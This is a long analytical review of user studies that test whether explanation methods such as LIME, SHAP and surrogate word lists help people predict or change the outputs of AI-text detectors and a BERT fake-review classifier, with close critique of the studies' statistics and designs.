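Two experiments measured faithfulness. In one, the researchers mixed random sentences from the human and ChatGPT documents. If a detector labels the mixture as machine-written, the word with the highest score should come from one of ChatGPT's sentences. In the other, they masked the ten highest-scoring words and recorded how much the detector's accuracy fell.

The remaining three experiments measured stability. The researchers ran each method five times on the same document to see whether the explanations agreed. They also replaced a single word without changing the prediction and checked whether the other words' scores stayed similar. In the third experiment, they cut words from the end of a document and had a language model write a new ending, repeating this until the prediction flipped. The new ending should have higher scores, on average, than the unchanged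 beginning.

The table shows averages over the three detectors. The agreement scores are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Experiment | Random scores | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word comes from the right kind of sentence | 56.5% | 54.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| Fall in accuracy after masking ten words (correct predictions only) | 51.2 points | 46.9 points | 28.3 points | 50.4 points |
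| Agreement between runs | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Agreement after one word changes | −0.14 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| New ending scores higher than the beginning | 49.8% | 58.7% | 28.9% | 77.4% |

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that SHAP performs best on all the automated measures, but the masking experiment does not support this. Masking ten random words lowered accuracy slightly more than masking the ten words SHAP scored highest. Ten words are a large part of such short documents, and the researchers warn that missing words may be a cue for a detector, since people sometimes leave words out by accident. The same problem could affect LIME and SHAP, which both query the detector on texts with masked words.

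SHAP's average agreement between runs, 0.70, is also less impressive than it looks. The version tested, the Partition explainer, involves no randomness, so its scores for the two RoBERTa detectors were identical every time. DetectGPT's own output varies from run to run, and the average implies that SHAP's agreement on it was only about 0.09.

The strongest evidence for SHAP comes from the mixed documents. On Guo's detector, SHAP's top word came from the right kind of sentence 81.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for random scores. On DetectGPT, SHAP and LIME were nearly equal, at 63.5% and 63.1%. SHAP's advantage in faithfulness may therefore be limited to fine-tuned networks.

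### Predicting the detector's output

The user study had 36 participants, all computer science students from bachelor's to doctoral level, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one detector and one type of explanation, so each explanation method had 12 participants and each combination of method and detector had only four.

The procedure followed Hase and Bansal's forward test. Participants predicted the detector's output for 18 new documents, once before and once after seeing explanations of the 18 documents they had studied.

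Schoenegger and colleagues paired each test document with a training document that had a similar explanation. If they had chosen documents at random, a cue that participants learned from one explanation might never have appeared in the test. The pairing makes the test more favourable to explanations than ordinary use, because someone checking a detector's output cannot expect the next text to resemble one they have already studied.

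| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +2.3 | .551 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.5 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −9.7 | .006 |

(The paper gives LIME's fall as 13.12%, which is relative to the starting accuracy.)

Each row is based on 216 predictions made before people saw the explanations and 216 made after. People made five more correct predictions after seeing SHAP's explanations, which could easily be due to chance or to practice, since nobody repeated the test without explanations. The study therefore does not show that SHAP helped people.

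The evidence that LIME made predictions worse is stronger. Participants in the LIME group made 21 fewer correct predictions than before, and their accuracy fell on all three detectors, though none of the three falls was individually significant. Practice cannot explain the fall, and tiredness should have lowered the other two groups' accuracy too. But the p-value assumes that the 216 predictions were independent when they came from only 12 people, so a few badly confused participants could account for much of the result.

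### Why the most popular explanations did worst

As they studied each explanation, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it showed why the detector had made its decision, helped them understand how the detector worked, and would help them predict its behaviour. LIME averaged 3.60, 3.37 and 3.31, SHAP 3.06, 2.86 and 2.84, and Anchors about 2.5 on all three. Hase and Bansal had found that ratings did not predict usefulness, but here LIME, the most highly rated method, was also the only one that significantly reduced people's accuracy. LIME's explanations of Solaiman's detector had the highest ratings of the nine combinations of method and detector, and the accuracy of the four people who saw them fell from 68.1% to 56.9%.

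Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the length of the explanations contributed to the result. LIME listed ten words, while SHAP gave every word in the document a score. A short list is easier to read and may seem easier to apply, but it can make people too confident in a few words. The study cannot separate the effect of length from the other differences between LIME and SHAP.

LIME may also have pointed people to the wrong words. On mixed documents labelled by Solaiman's detector, its top word came from the right kind of sentence only 40.2% of the time, significantly less often than with random scores (48.4%). This cannot be the whole explanation, because LIME did as well as SHAP on DetectGPT's mixed documents, yet people's accuracy on DetectGPT fell by 11 points.

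Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing any of these explanations to untrained users of the detectors. They recommend SHAP for researchers who want to inspect a model or a dataset.

### Unfamiliar cues

People who see "hilarious" highlighted in a film review know which class it counts towards. They don't know this when a detector's explanation highlights "refers" or "can", and the real cue may be how often a word occurs or how the sentences are built. Experts do not know much more, and *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) treats it as an open question whether detectors recognise stable signs of machine authorship or only quirks of particular datasets.

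Schoenegger's participants could probably score well partly by guessing the true label, which unfamiliar cues should in principle prevent. They averaged 73% before seeing any explanations, and the researchers balanced the documents between "human" and "machine" predictions, not between correct and incorrect ones. Guo's detector was almost always right, so anyone who recognised ChatGPT's style could predict the detector's output without knowing how it worked. The participants were computer science students in the spring of 2024, so they had presumably read a good deal of ChatGPT's writing.

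That suggests another possible reason for LIME's result. Participants may have started with a vague but fairly accurate impression of ChatGPT's style, then replaced it with a rule, based on a few words, that did not carry over to new documents. This is only a guess, because the study did not ask participants how they made their predictions.

Unfamiliar cues also make the test harder. Participants had to learn from 18 documents which words mattered and in which direction, so the lack of improvement is not strong evidence against attributions for classifiers with more obvious cues. But Hase and Bansal found no clear improvement on film reviews either. Instead of word scores, *ExaGPT* (2025) supports a detector's decision with similar passages of known origin, which readers can compare with the text.

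### SHAP and false alarms

A teacher whose software flags an essay as machine-written wants to know whether the flag is correct. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied this kind of problem with tabular data. Participants judged whether each case that a classifier had labelled positive was a true or a false alarm.

In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten people whom a random forest had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. Students saw the five census features the forest used and its confidence, gave an answer, and then answered again with SHAP scores added. They were right 59% of the time without the scores and 61% with them (p = .346). Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and ruled out a difference of five points or more.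 This is much better evidence that SHAP made little difference than a non-significant result alone.

A second experiment used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. Its 57 participants saw SHAP scores for half of the cases. Two groups saw scores for different cases, so practice could not favour either condition. Again, the scores made no significant difference to accuracy. This experiment was much less precise, and its results are compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

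The SHAP scores did affect people's reasoning. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large score for it. In the first experiment, students' written reflections show that they relied mainly on the features and then on the classifier's confidence. They used SHAP largely to check whether the classifier's reasons made sense, and mentally adjusted its confidence when a score looked odd. For example, one group discounted the classifier's rather low confidence that a person had a high income, because a capital gain had lowered that confidence.

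The reliance on confidence could easily carry over to text, since a detector can report its confidence too. Readers can judge whether SHAP's reasons make sense only when the features have familiar meanings. They know how a capital gain should relate to income but not how the word "refers" should relate to machine authorship, so SHAP may be even less useful for checking a detector's alarms.

### Overestimated understanding

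People often believe they understand how a bicycle or a lock works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) investigated whether SHAP explanations create a similar illusion. A random forest used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk that borrowers would default. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with each cell coloured by its SHAP score. They could load more requests and invent their own.

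Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the table, after writing an explanation of the model, after a test of eight prediction questions, and after seeing their results.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
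| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the scores and seeing their results, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the online participants lowered their ratings. The moderated participants answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Explaining the model in writing made many of the moderated participants more modest, but the online participants, who spent less time on it, mostly stayed confident until they saw their results.

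SHAP caused only part of this overconfidence. The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, higher than their final rating, and seeing SHAP scores raised that initial rating by 0.42. Everyone saw SHAP scores before taking the test, so the study does not show whether their real understanding rose as well.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They noticed that the features interacted but often misjudged how much. One participant remembered a rule that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but the rule left out another feature that also mattered.

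Chromik and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to text. Their participants learned by comparing the scores for one column, such as credit history, across borrowers, which is impossible with documents. Text explanations are therefore harder to learn from, but this does not make people less confident in their understanding. They could overestimate it just as much with a text classifier, which would fit LIME's high ratings in the detector study.

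Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a comparable gap using language models in place of people. The models had to estimate the error of a forecast of household energy use. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between estimates made without explanations (35.8%) and those made with SHAP scores and figures on the forecasting model's past performance (41.7%). Their average confidence rose significantly, from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5. Language models may report confidence for different reasons than people do, so this is at most weak support for Chromik's finding.

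### Predictions near the decision boundary

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people understand explanations less well near a classifier's decision boundary, which separates the inputs it assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. The classifier's confidence is usually low there. In the study, a neural network sorted Boston apartments into three price classes using five features. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they knew about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanations.

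The 46 participants had experience with machine learning or data science; 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. After studying explanations for three apartments, they answered questions about how the features of two others affected the prediction. The SHAP group's average score fell from 8.18 for the apartment far from the boundary to 5.55 for the one close to it, while the LIME group's score did not change significantly.

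The comparison involves one apartment of each kind, and any other difference between the two could have caused the fall, so it is too early to conclude that SHAP is generally harder to understand near decision boundaries. The problem could plausibly occur with text. When a classifier is close to undecided between two classes, words with positive and negative scores often nearly cancel out, and a reader has to add up many small numbers to see which class they favor.

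In a later task, participants predicted the network's output for two apartments that it had misclassified. They got 34% right with SHAP and 42% with LIME, while random guessing among the three classes would give 33%. They then saw examples near the decision boundary with explanations, some of them misclassified, and answered again, scoring 52% with SHAP and 65% with LIME. Participants saw the same two apartments both times, so some of the improvement may come from practice. But showing people a classifier's mistakes is also easy with text, and seems worth trying with detectors.

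LIME's advantage in the second round was significant, the opposite of what Schoenegger and colleagues found. One reason may be that LIME explains tabular data with ranges, such as F1 below 0.26, which people can apply directly to a new apartment, whereas a list of words has no equivalent. Participants also misread SHAP's charts because the scale changed from one example to the next, so a tiny effect could have a long bar. SHAP's text plots can mislead in the same way, because their colours adjust to the largest score in each text.

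Jalali and colleagues could hide the names of their features, but an explanation of a text classifier has to show the words, and readers will always bring their own ideas of what those words mean.

### Written explanations in place of highlights

Several newer studies give people written explanations instead of word scores alone. The largest tested explanations for a classifier that separates genuine from fake product reviews. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations based on their answers, mentioning cues such as personal detail and emotional tone. They compared the written explanations with highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a network's output back through its layers to the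 words. The 166 participants found the written explanations easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive.

Naveed and colleagues argue that highlighted words work best when the classes have different vocabularies, as in sentiment classification, but that genuine and fake reviews use much the same words. Their argument fits the results on detectors. But their participants gave ratings rather than predicting the classifier's output, and explanations built from people's own ideas about fake reviews are likely to sound plausible whatever the classifier relied on.

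Smaller studies have the same limitation. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay participants rated the clarity of SHAP charts at 1.55, and at 3.28 when a language model added an explanation suited to the context. Doctors gave high ratings with or without the added text. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* is closer to the detector study because it applies SHAP to BERT's classifications of messages as hate speech. Eight people gave 9,600 ratings of 100 classifications under four conditions, one of which added SHAP scores to a written explanation. The study judges faithfulness partly by agreement with words that human annotators had marked as hateful, but such agreement measures plausibility.

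## The hotel review experiment on BERT

People can rate an explanation highly without having learned anything about the classifier. In a 2022 AAAI paper, Arora and colleagues tested whether explanations teach people enough to change a classifier's output. Participants studied a hotel review classifier with explanations, then edited new reviews without them, trying to make the classifier less confident. On BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients made participants better at this, but they clearly improved with a list of 40 words from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT.

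### Why fake reviews

The 1,600 reviews, half genuine and half fake, come from a collection that Ott and colleagues published in 2011. Arora and colleagues trained BERT and a logistic regression, a linear model that ignores word order, to tell the genuine reviews from the fake ones. BERT classified 89.8% of the test reviews correctly and the logistic regression 87.8%, while people manage about 60%.

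This gap is the main reason for choosing the task. People have little to learn from explanations of how a model classifies film reviews. But a classifier that gets nearly 90% of hotel reviews right must be using patterns that people miss, so a method that reveals those patterns should make a visible difference.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives some recent support for this reasoning, though it used language models in place of people. On IMDb film reviews, the language models' guesses matched the true label nearly every time, whatever explanations the prompt contained. Explanations helped most when the classes were easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

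Arora and colleagues also thought that people who are bad at a task have no preconceptions about it that could interfere. This is less convincing, because wrong preconceptions can also make people do badly. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people are often wrong about which signs give a liar away. It also cites work suggesting that people mostly rely on valid signs, but that these signs are too weak to be much use. In either case, participants arrive with ideas about what fake reviews look like. Random assignment to groups keeps these ideas from favouring one explanation over another, but the ideas may still make every explanation harder to learn from.

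### Guessing, editing and live feedback

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They first did a trial with two reviews, and the researchers turned away anyone who guessed within five seconds, skipped the editing or broke the editing rules. The main study lasted 90 minutes and paid $20, plus 10 cents for every correct guess and 20 cents for every prediction the participant flipped. It had 173 participants in seven groups, two for the logistic regression and five for BERT. Each group had 25 people except one, which had 23 after the researchers disqualified two for breaking the rules.

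For each review, participants first guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. They then saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and had three minutes to edit the text. The confidence updated about three seconds after each edit, and the exercise ended early if the label changed.

In the paper's example, a reviewer complains about a weekend trip with "My family", and BERT labels the review as fake. The participant has changed "looked nice" to "were nice", which lowered BERT's confidence by only 1.3 points, to 96.8%. The highlights on "My" and "family" suggest a better hypothesis, that fake reviews may tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as the reviewer's companions. The participant can test this by replacing "My family and I" with "We" and seeing how the confidence changes. Hase and Bansal's students had no way to test such a guess.

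Without restrictions, anyone could flip a prediction by writing a different review. Arora and colleagues therefore required that the edited review convey the same experience of the hotel. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add "The staff was unfriendly". The researchers discarded submissions that deleted half of the original words or changed almost all of the text, then read the rest and rejected any that broke the rules.

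Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test after every two training reviews. The test reviews showed the live confidence but not the highlights or the word list. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each participant saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

This made the control group hard to beat, because people without explanations could still learn a good deal by experimenting. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, a study on images with 240 participants, suggests the same difficulty. People who only compared images with the model's predictions were better at identifying what influenced those predictions than people who saw concept-based explanations.

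### Training a linear model on BERT's answers

Of the five BERT groups, one saw no explanation, one saw LIME highlights and one saw integrated gradients highlights. The other two saw explanations from a global surrogate. To build it, Arora and colleagues downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, had BERT label each one, and trained a linear model on those labels. They didn't need to know which reviews were genuine, because the surrogate only had to reproduce BERT's labels.

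The surrogate agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this fidelity figure is hard to interpret. The paper does not make clear whether the surrogate was trained on the same reviews. If it was, its fidelity on new ones would probably be lower. The paper also does not give the share of downloaded reviews that BERT labelled genuine. If that share were 80%, a surrogate that labelled every review genuine would have a fidelity of 80%. Finally, the paper gives no fidelity figure for the reviews the participants were editing, which came from Ott's collection, where fakes are presumably much more common than on TripAdvisor.

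One group saw each review with its words highlighted according to their coefficients in the surrogate. The other group saw the same highlights plus a list of cue words, the 20 words with the largest coefficients for each class. The list was the same for every training review.

For the logistic regression, one group saw no explanation and the other saw highlights based on the model's coefficients. These highlights were completely faithful because the model computes its prediction from those coefficients.

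### What participants could do with BERT

The table shows how often participants flipped BERT's prediction and how far they lowered its confidence in its original answer, in percentage points.

| Explanation during training | Flipped in training | Flipped at test | Fall in confidence in training | Fall in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
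| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Surrogate's coefficients | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Surrogate's coefficients and 40 cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Participants who had studied the cue words flipped about three of their ten test reviews, while the control group flipped just over one. LIME did not help even while its highlights were on the screen. Integrated gradients helped during training, but the benefit almost disappeared once the highlights were removed.

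On BERT, the number of flips and the fall in confidence are closely related, so the two columns of test results are not independent evidence. In the paper's example, BERT started at about 98% confidence, so flipping its prediction meant lowering its confidence by at least 48 points. If that is typical, the flips alone account for at least 15 points of the 23.6-point fall in confidence in the cue word group and at least 6 points of the 9.2-point fall in the control group.

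No explanation helped participants guess BERT's predictions. The control group guessed 57.1% correctly, and the other groups between 55.7% (cue words) and 60.5% (the surrogate's coefficients alone). Someone who ignored BERT and just tried to judge which reviews were fake, with the usual human accuracy of 60%, would agree with BERT about 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated to BERT's. Every group therefore did about as well as if they had learned nothing about BERT.

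These figures combine the guesses on training and test reviews, which Arora and colleagues could do because participants always guessed before they saw a review's explanation. But the averages therefore include guesses from the first few minutes, when nobody had learned much, so they would understate any improvement towards the end.

The logistic regression results show that unfaithful explanations were not the only problem. With the model's own coefficients highlighted, participants lowered its confidence by 21.3 points in training, compared with 8.0 points for the control group. At test, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. Participants who had been given the highlights guessed 54.5% of the predictions correctly, compared with 53.1% for the control group. Even though the highlights were perfectly accurate for this linear model, participants seem to have used them mainly to change the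 review in front of them, and remembered little.

### How certain the differences are

Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of each explanation with a mixed-effects model:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}}\,x_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}\,x_{\text{cohort}}$$

Here $y$ is the result (such as the fall in confidence), $\beta_0$ is the level without explanations, and $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the amount an explanation adds. The last term corrects for differences between the test reviews. The researchers divided participants at random into five cohorts, each with its own test reviews, so that the conclusions would not depend on a few easy or hard reviews. Everyone saw the same 20 training reviews.

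The table gives the estimated differences from the BERT control group, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Subtracting the averages above gives slightly different numbers because the statistical model adjusts for cohort.

| Explanation during training | Flipped at test | Fall in confidence at test | Correct guesses, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) |
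| Integrated gradients | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) |
| Surrogate's coefficients | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) |
| Surrogate's coefficients and 40 cue words | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) |

Only the group with the cue words did clearly better than the control group at test. The surrogate's coefficients alone reached p < 0.1 on both editing measures but not the usual 0.05 threshold, and with four explanations compared, one such result is not surprising. Arora and colleagues nevertheless write that the coefficients helped participants reduce BERT's confidence both in training and at test, which is a reasonable guess but is not established by the regression.

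The paper has a similar problem with the logistic regression. In the text, Arora and colleagues report that its coefficients gave an advantage of 3.0 points at test, significant at p < 0.05. Their regression table lists 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and marks it as p < 0.1. The 3.0 is the raw difference between the two group averages, so the smaller p-value may come from a simpler test that ignores the cohorts. The mismatch remains in the August 2022 revision, and the abstract presents the finding without qualification.

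The result for LIME is more informative than the inconclusive results of Hase and Bansal. At the usual confidence level, the interval rules out that LIME added more than 2.8 points to the fall in BERT's confidence, far less than the cue words added. Arora and colleagues do not report how many altered copies LIME used. The program had to recalculate the highlights after every edit, and the default of 5,000 queries to BERT would have made that slow. If the researchers used fewer copies, LIME's explanations were less stable than they could have been. The intervals for integrated gradients do not rule out a modest benefit. The experiment did not test SHAP, so it gives no direct evidence about it.

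The regression has no term for individual participants, although each participant edited ten test reviews and some people are better editors than others. If the researchers fitted it to the results for single reviews, treating those results as independent would make the intervals too narrow. Correcting this is unlikely to overturn the main finding, because the interval for the cue words would have to be about two and a half times as wide to include zero. That would require a correlation of about 0.6 between one person's results on different reviews, which seems too high for a task that depends so much on the review. But the result for the surrogate's coefficients is weaker, and the correction could easily widen its interval enough to include zero.

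### Following the highlights

Arora and colleagues had recorded every edit, so they could check whether LIME failed because participants ignored its highlights. They counted how often people changed a word among the top 20% of highlighted words in the review. Someone who edited words at random would do so about 20% of the time.

| Highlights | First deletion | First substitution | All deletions | All substitutions |
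|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, on BERT | 56.8% | 67.2% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| Integrated gradients, on BERT | 48.1% | 50.8% | 32.4% | 45.9% |
| Surrogate's coefficients, on BERT | 42.5% | 47.1% | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Own coefficients, on logistic regression | 48.5% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 41.8% |

Participants paid attention to all four kinds of highlighting and followed LIME's most closely, at least at the start. In every group, a larger share of first edits than of all edits changed highlighted words. People seem to have tried the highlighted words first before moving on to others, perhaps because the model's confidence had not changed enough.

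Changing a highlighted word lowered the model's confidence more than changing another word, but how much more depended on the method. Changing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the surrogate lowered confidence more than changing words highlighted by LIME. Participants paid attention to LIME's highlights, but changing those words often made little difference.

This may be because LIME's weights come from copies of the review with about half the words removed on average, whereas participants changed only a word or two in a complete review. The same word may affect BERT's prediction differently in the two cases. The surrogate did not have this problem because it was trained on BERT's predictions for complete reviews. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, since it did not compare different ways of running LIME.

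Participants who saw the cue words in training continued to insert and delete them at test, when the list was no longer on the screen. At test, 18.2% of their insertions and 23.7% of their deletions contained a cue word, slightly more than the 17.1% and 21.2% in training. They had seen the list with all 20 training reviews and may have remembered it, and because they were working online, some could have written it down. Either would explain why their advantage over the control group lasted. They lowered BERT's confidence by 19.1 points more than the control group in training and 14.3 points more at test, so they kept about three quarters of their advantage. People who saw the surrogate's coefficients without the list kept less than half of theirs, and people who saw the logistic regression's coefficients kept about a fifth.

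### What made the word list work

Arora and colleagues conclude that a linear model's associations can provide insight into BERT. However, the most successful explanation differed from LIME's highlights in several ways, any of which could have produced the result. It was global rather than local, came from a separate linear model rather than from queries to BERT about one review, and included a list, whereas LIME's highlights covered only words in that review.

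The group that saw the surrogate's coefficients without the list helps narrow down the cause a little, because its explanations looked the same as LIME's. These participants lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 14.9 points at test, compared with 6.1 points for the LIME group, and the confidence intervals of the two averages do not overlap. The list can't explain this difference. The scope of the explanations could, since a word has the same coefficient in every review, which makes it easier to learn. The surrogate could equally have found words that matter more to BERT.

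Adding the list increased the drop in confidence from 14.9 to 23.6 points. The list repeated the same few words, which made them easier to remember. Highlights can only mark words already in the review, so they mainly suggest what to remove. The list also showed participants which words counted towards "genuine" and which towards "fake", including words that were not in the review. Someone trying to make a review look genuine could therefore add a word from the list. The analysis of edits shows that people did insert cue words, but not how much of the drop in confidence came from those insertions.

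Other combinations would have separated these explanations. The researchers could have run LIME or integrated gradients on many reviews, averaged the scores for each word, and given participants the 40 highest-scoring words. If that list had worked as well as the surrogate's, the format would explain the result. They could also have shown the surrogate's list without highlights, or given the logistic regression group a list of the words with the largest coefficients. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) sorts explanation methods by scope and output format, which changed together in this experiment.

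Naveed and colleagues' study of fake product reviews also suggests that format matters. Participants found highlighting alone insufficient and wanted it to be more selective, with notes on why particular words mattered. A list sorted by class partly meets that demand because it shows which class each word supports.

It is also unclear whether the list taught people about BERT or about the reviews. BERT and the logistic regression learned from the same 1,600 reviews and were almost equally accurate, so they probably rely on many of the same words. A list taken from the logistic regression, or from the words most unevenly divided between genuine and fake reviews, might have worked just as well on BERT. That would seriously weaken the claim that imitating BERT reveals something about BERT in particular, though it would not matter to someone who only wants to influence BERT. Giving another group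 such a list would have tested this.

### Editing as a measure of understanding

Arora and colleagues prefer editing to prediction partly because it can detect when someone has partly understood the model by learning only a few of the words that matter. They also point out that editing distinguished between explanations when prediction did not, and they recommend it for future studies.

Clear differences are not enough to justify the editing test, since a test can produce them while measuring something else. The best argument for editing is that it tests whether participants know what causes the classifier's output. A participant who deletes "family" and sees BERT's confidence drop has identified a word that affects the output. In a prediction test, the same participant could do well by recognising fake reviews, without knowing anything about the classifier.

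The main difficulty is that live feedback lets people succeed by trial and error. An algorithm called TextFooler also works this way. It ranks the words in a text by their importance to the classifier and replaces them one after another with similar words until the prediction flips. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that TextFooler flipped 99.4% of a BERT-style model's predictions on film reviews. The algorithm would therefore get nearly full marks in an editing test without understanding the classifier.

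This objection applies to any single score but less to the difference between two groups. The control group had the same feedback and the same three minutes, so the extra 14.3 points must come from something the other participants learned from the explanations. That knowledge could still be quite narrow. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a school that considers the number of books in a child's home when deciding on admission, and parents who respond by buying an attic full of unread books. Knowing this one true fact about how the school decides is enough for the parents to change the decision, but not to predict which other children get in.

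The cue word group was in a similar position. It was the best at changing BERT's output, but guessed only 55.7% of its predictions correctly. Based on the regression, the list is unlikely to have improved the group's guesses by more than 3.6 points on average. Participants had learned some words that BERT responds to and could apply this knowledge to new reviews. That is part of understanding a classifier, and may be the most useful part for a developer who wants to find and remove a shortcut, but participants were still far from knowing how BERT would classify a given review.

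Editing can also succeed through a habit that has nothing to do with the classifier. Pfründer and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite statements to fool a classifier that separates true from deceptive ones. It succeeded with most of the deceptive statements but almost never made a true one look deceptive, probably because its rewriting adds general features that the classifier associates with truth, whatever the aim. Tests on deceptive statements alone would have made Llama's grasp of the classifier seem very good. Arora and colleagues do not report separate results for reviews that BERT had classified as genuine and those it had classified as fake, so readers cannot tell whether there was a similar imbalance among their participants.

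A stricter test would have people choose an edit without seeing its effect. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes such a questionnaire for a model that classifies records of students' actions, rather than text. Participants see the model's input and output and choose from a list the change that would alter the prediction. This prevents trial and error but still tests whether participants understand what causes the prediction. Arora and colleagues could have approximated this test with their existing data by comparing only each participant's first edit of each test review.

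The experiment also shows a risk, because people who write fake reviews could use a list of cue words to get their reviews past a classifier. *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (Zhang, 2022) treats this as a trade-off between transparency and gaming, and notes that organisations are reluctant to reveal details of their algorithms. Its proposal, which applies to explanations by example, is meant to give people some idea of how a model works while still preventing them from gaming it.

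### Other editing experiments

No one appears to have directly replicated the hotel review experiment. Two other studies in which people edited texts against a BERT-style model with live feedback help put its results in context, although neither compared people with and without explanations.

Mozes and colleagues asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to fool RoBERTa on film reviews by replacing single words. Colours showed how much the model's confidence changed when a program replaced each word with an unknown one. Workers had to try at least 15 versions of each review. They flipped 48.8% of 170 reviews, about four times the rate of the BERT control group in the hotel experiment. But they had far more time, an average of 111 minutes for four reviews instead of three minutes for one. They also knew which words express praise and blame.

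Many of those flips were not valid. Workers were told to preserve each review's sentiment, but other readers judged that only 58% of the successful edits did so. By that standard, workers produced a valid flip for about 28% of the reviews. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), which analyses the workers' strategies, therefore leaves out the edits that changed the sentiment.

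In the hotel experiment, Arora and colleagues checked the edits themselves and did not have independent readers judge them. They do not report whether they knew which group a participant belonged to, or how many edits they rejected from each group. Participants given the list of cue words were more tempted to force unsuitable words into a review. If more of their edits changed the meaning without the researchers noticing, the list would look more effective than it was. Independent ratings of the edited reviews would show whether this happened.

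Pfründer and colleagues included such a check. In their preregistered experiment, each participant rewrote one statement up to ten times to fool ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and saw the classifier's answer and confidence after each attempt. Independent readers judged whether the new versions still fitted a summary of the original, and the researchers removed the lowest-rated human versions. About 52% of the rest flipped the classifier's answer, although participants had no explanations to help them. This suggests that the hotel experiment's control group might have done much better with more time, which might have reduced the advantage of the cue words. The comparison is only rough, because ModernBERT was less accurate on its task than BERT was on hotel reviews, and participants could rewrite whole sentences.

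Researchers who test explanations still mostly ask for predictions. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), participants saw real and deceptive reviews with highlights based on LIME, but they also saw the model's prediction and had no editing task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the researchers supply altered inputs, and a person or language model only predicts the output. The evidence that a surrogate's word list helps people influence BERT therefore still comes from one group of about 25 people working with one classifier.

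## Simple models trained to imitate a classifier

The 40 cue words that helped people change BERT's predictions came from a global surrogate. Anyone who can run a classifier can build a surrogate for it, but judging how much the surrogate reveals about the classifier is harder.

### Building a surrogate

Arora and colleagues trained a linear model on BERT's labels for thousands of hotel reviews, but a decision tree or a list of rules can also serve as the surrogate. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a method that takes only a few lines of Python. A neural network labels every example, and a decision tree with at most three levels is trained to predict those labels. The tree applies at most three tests to any input, so a person can follow it. The last step is to check how often the surrogate matches the classifier on inputs held out of training.

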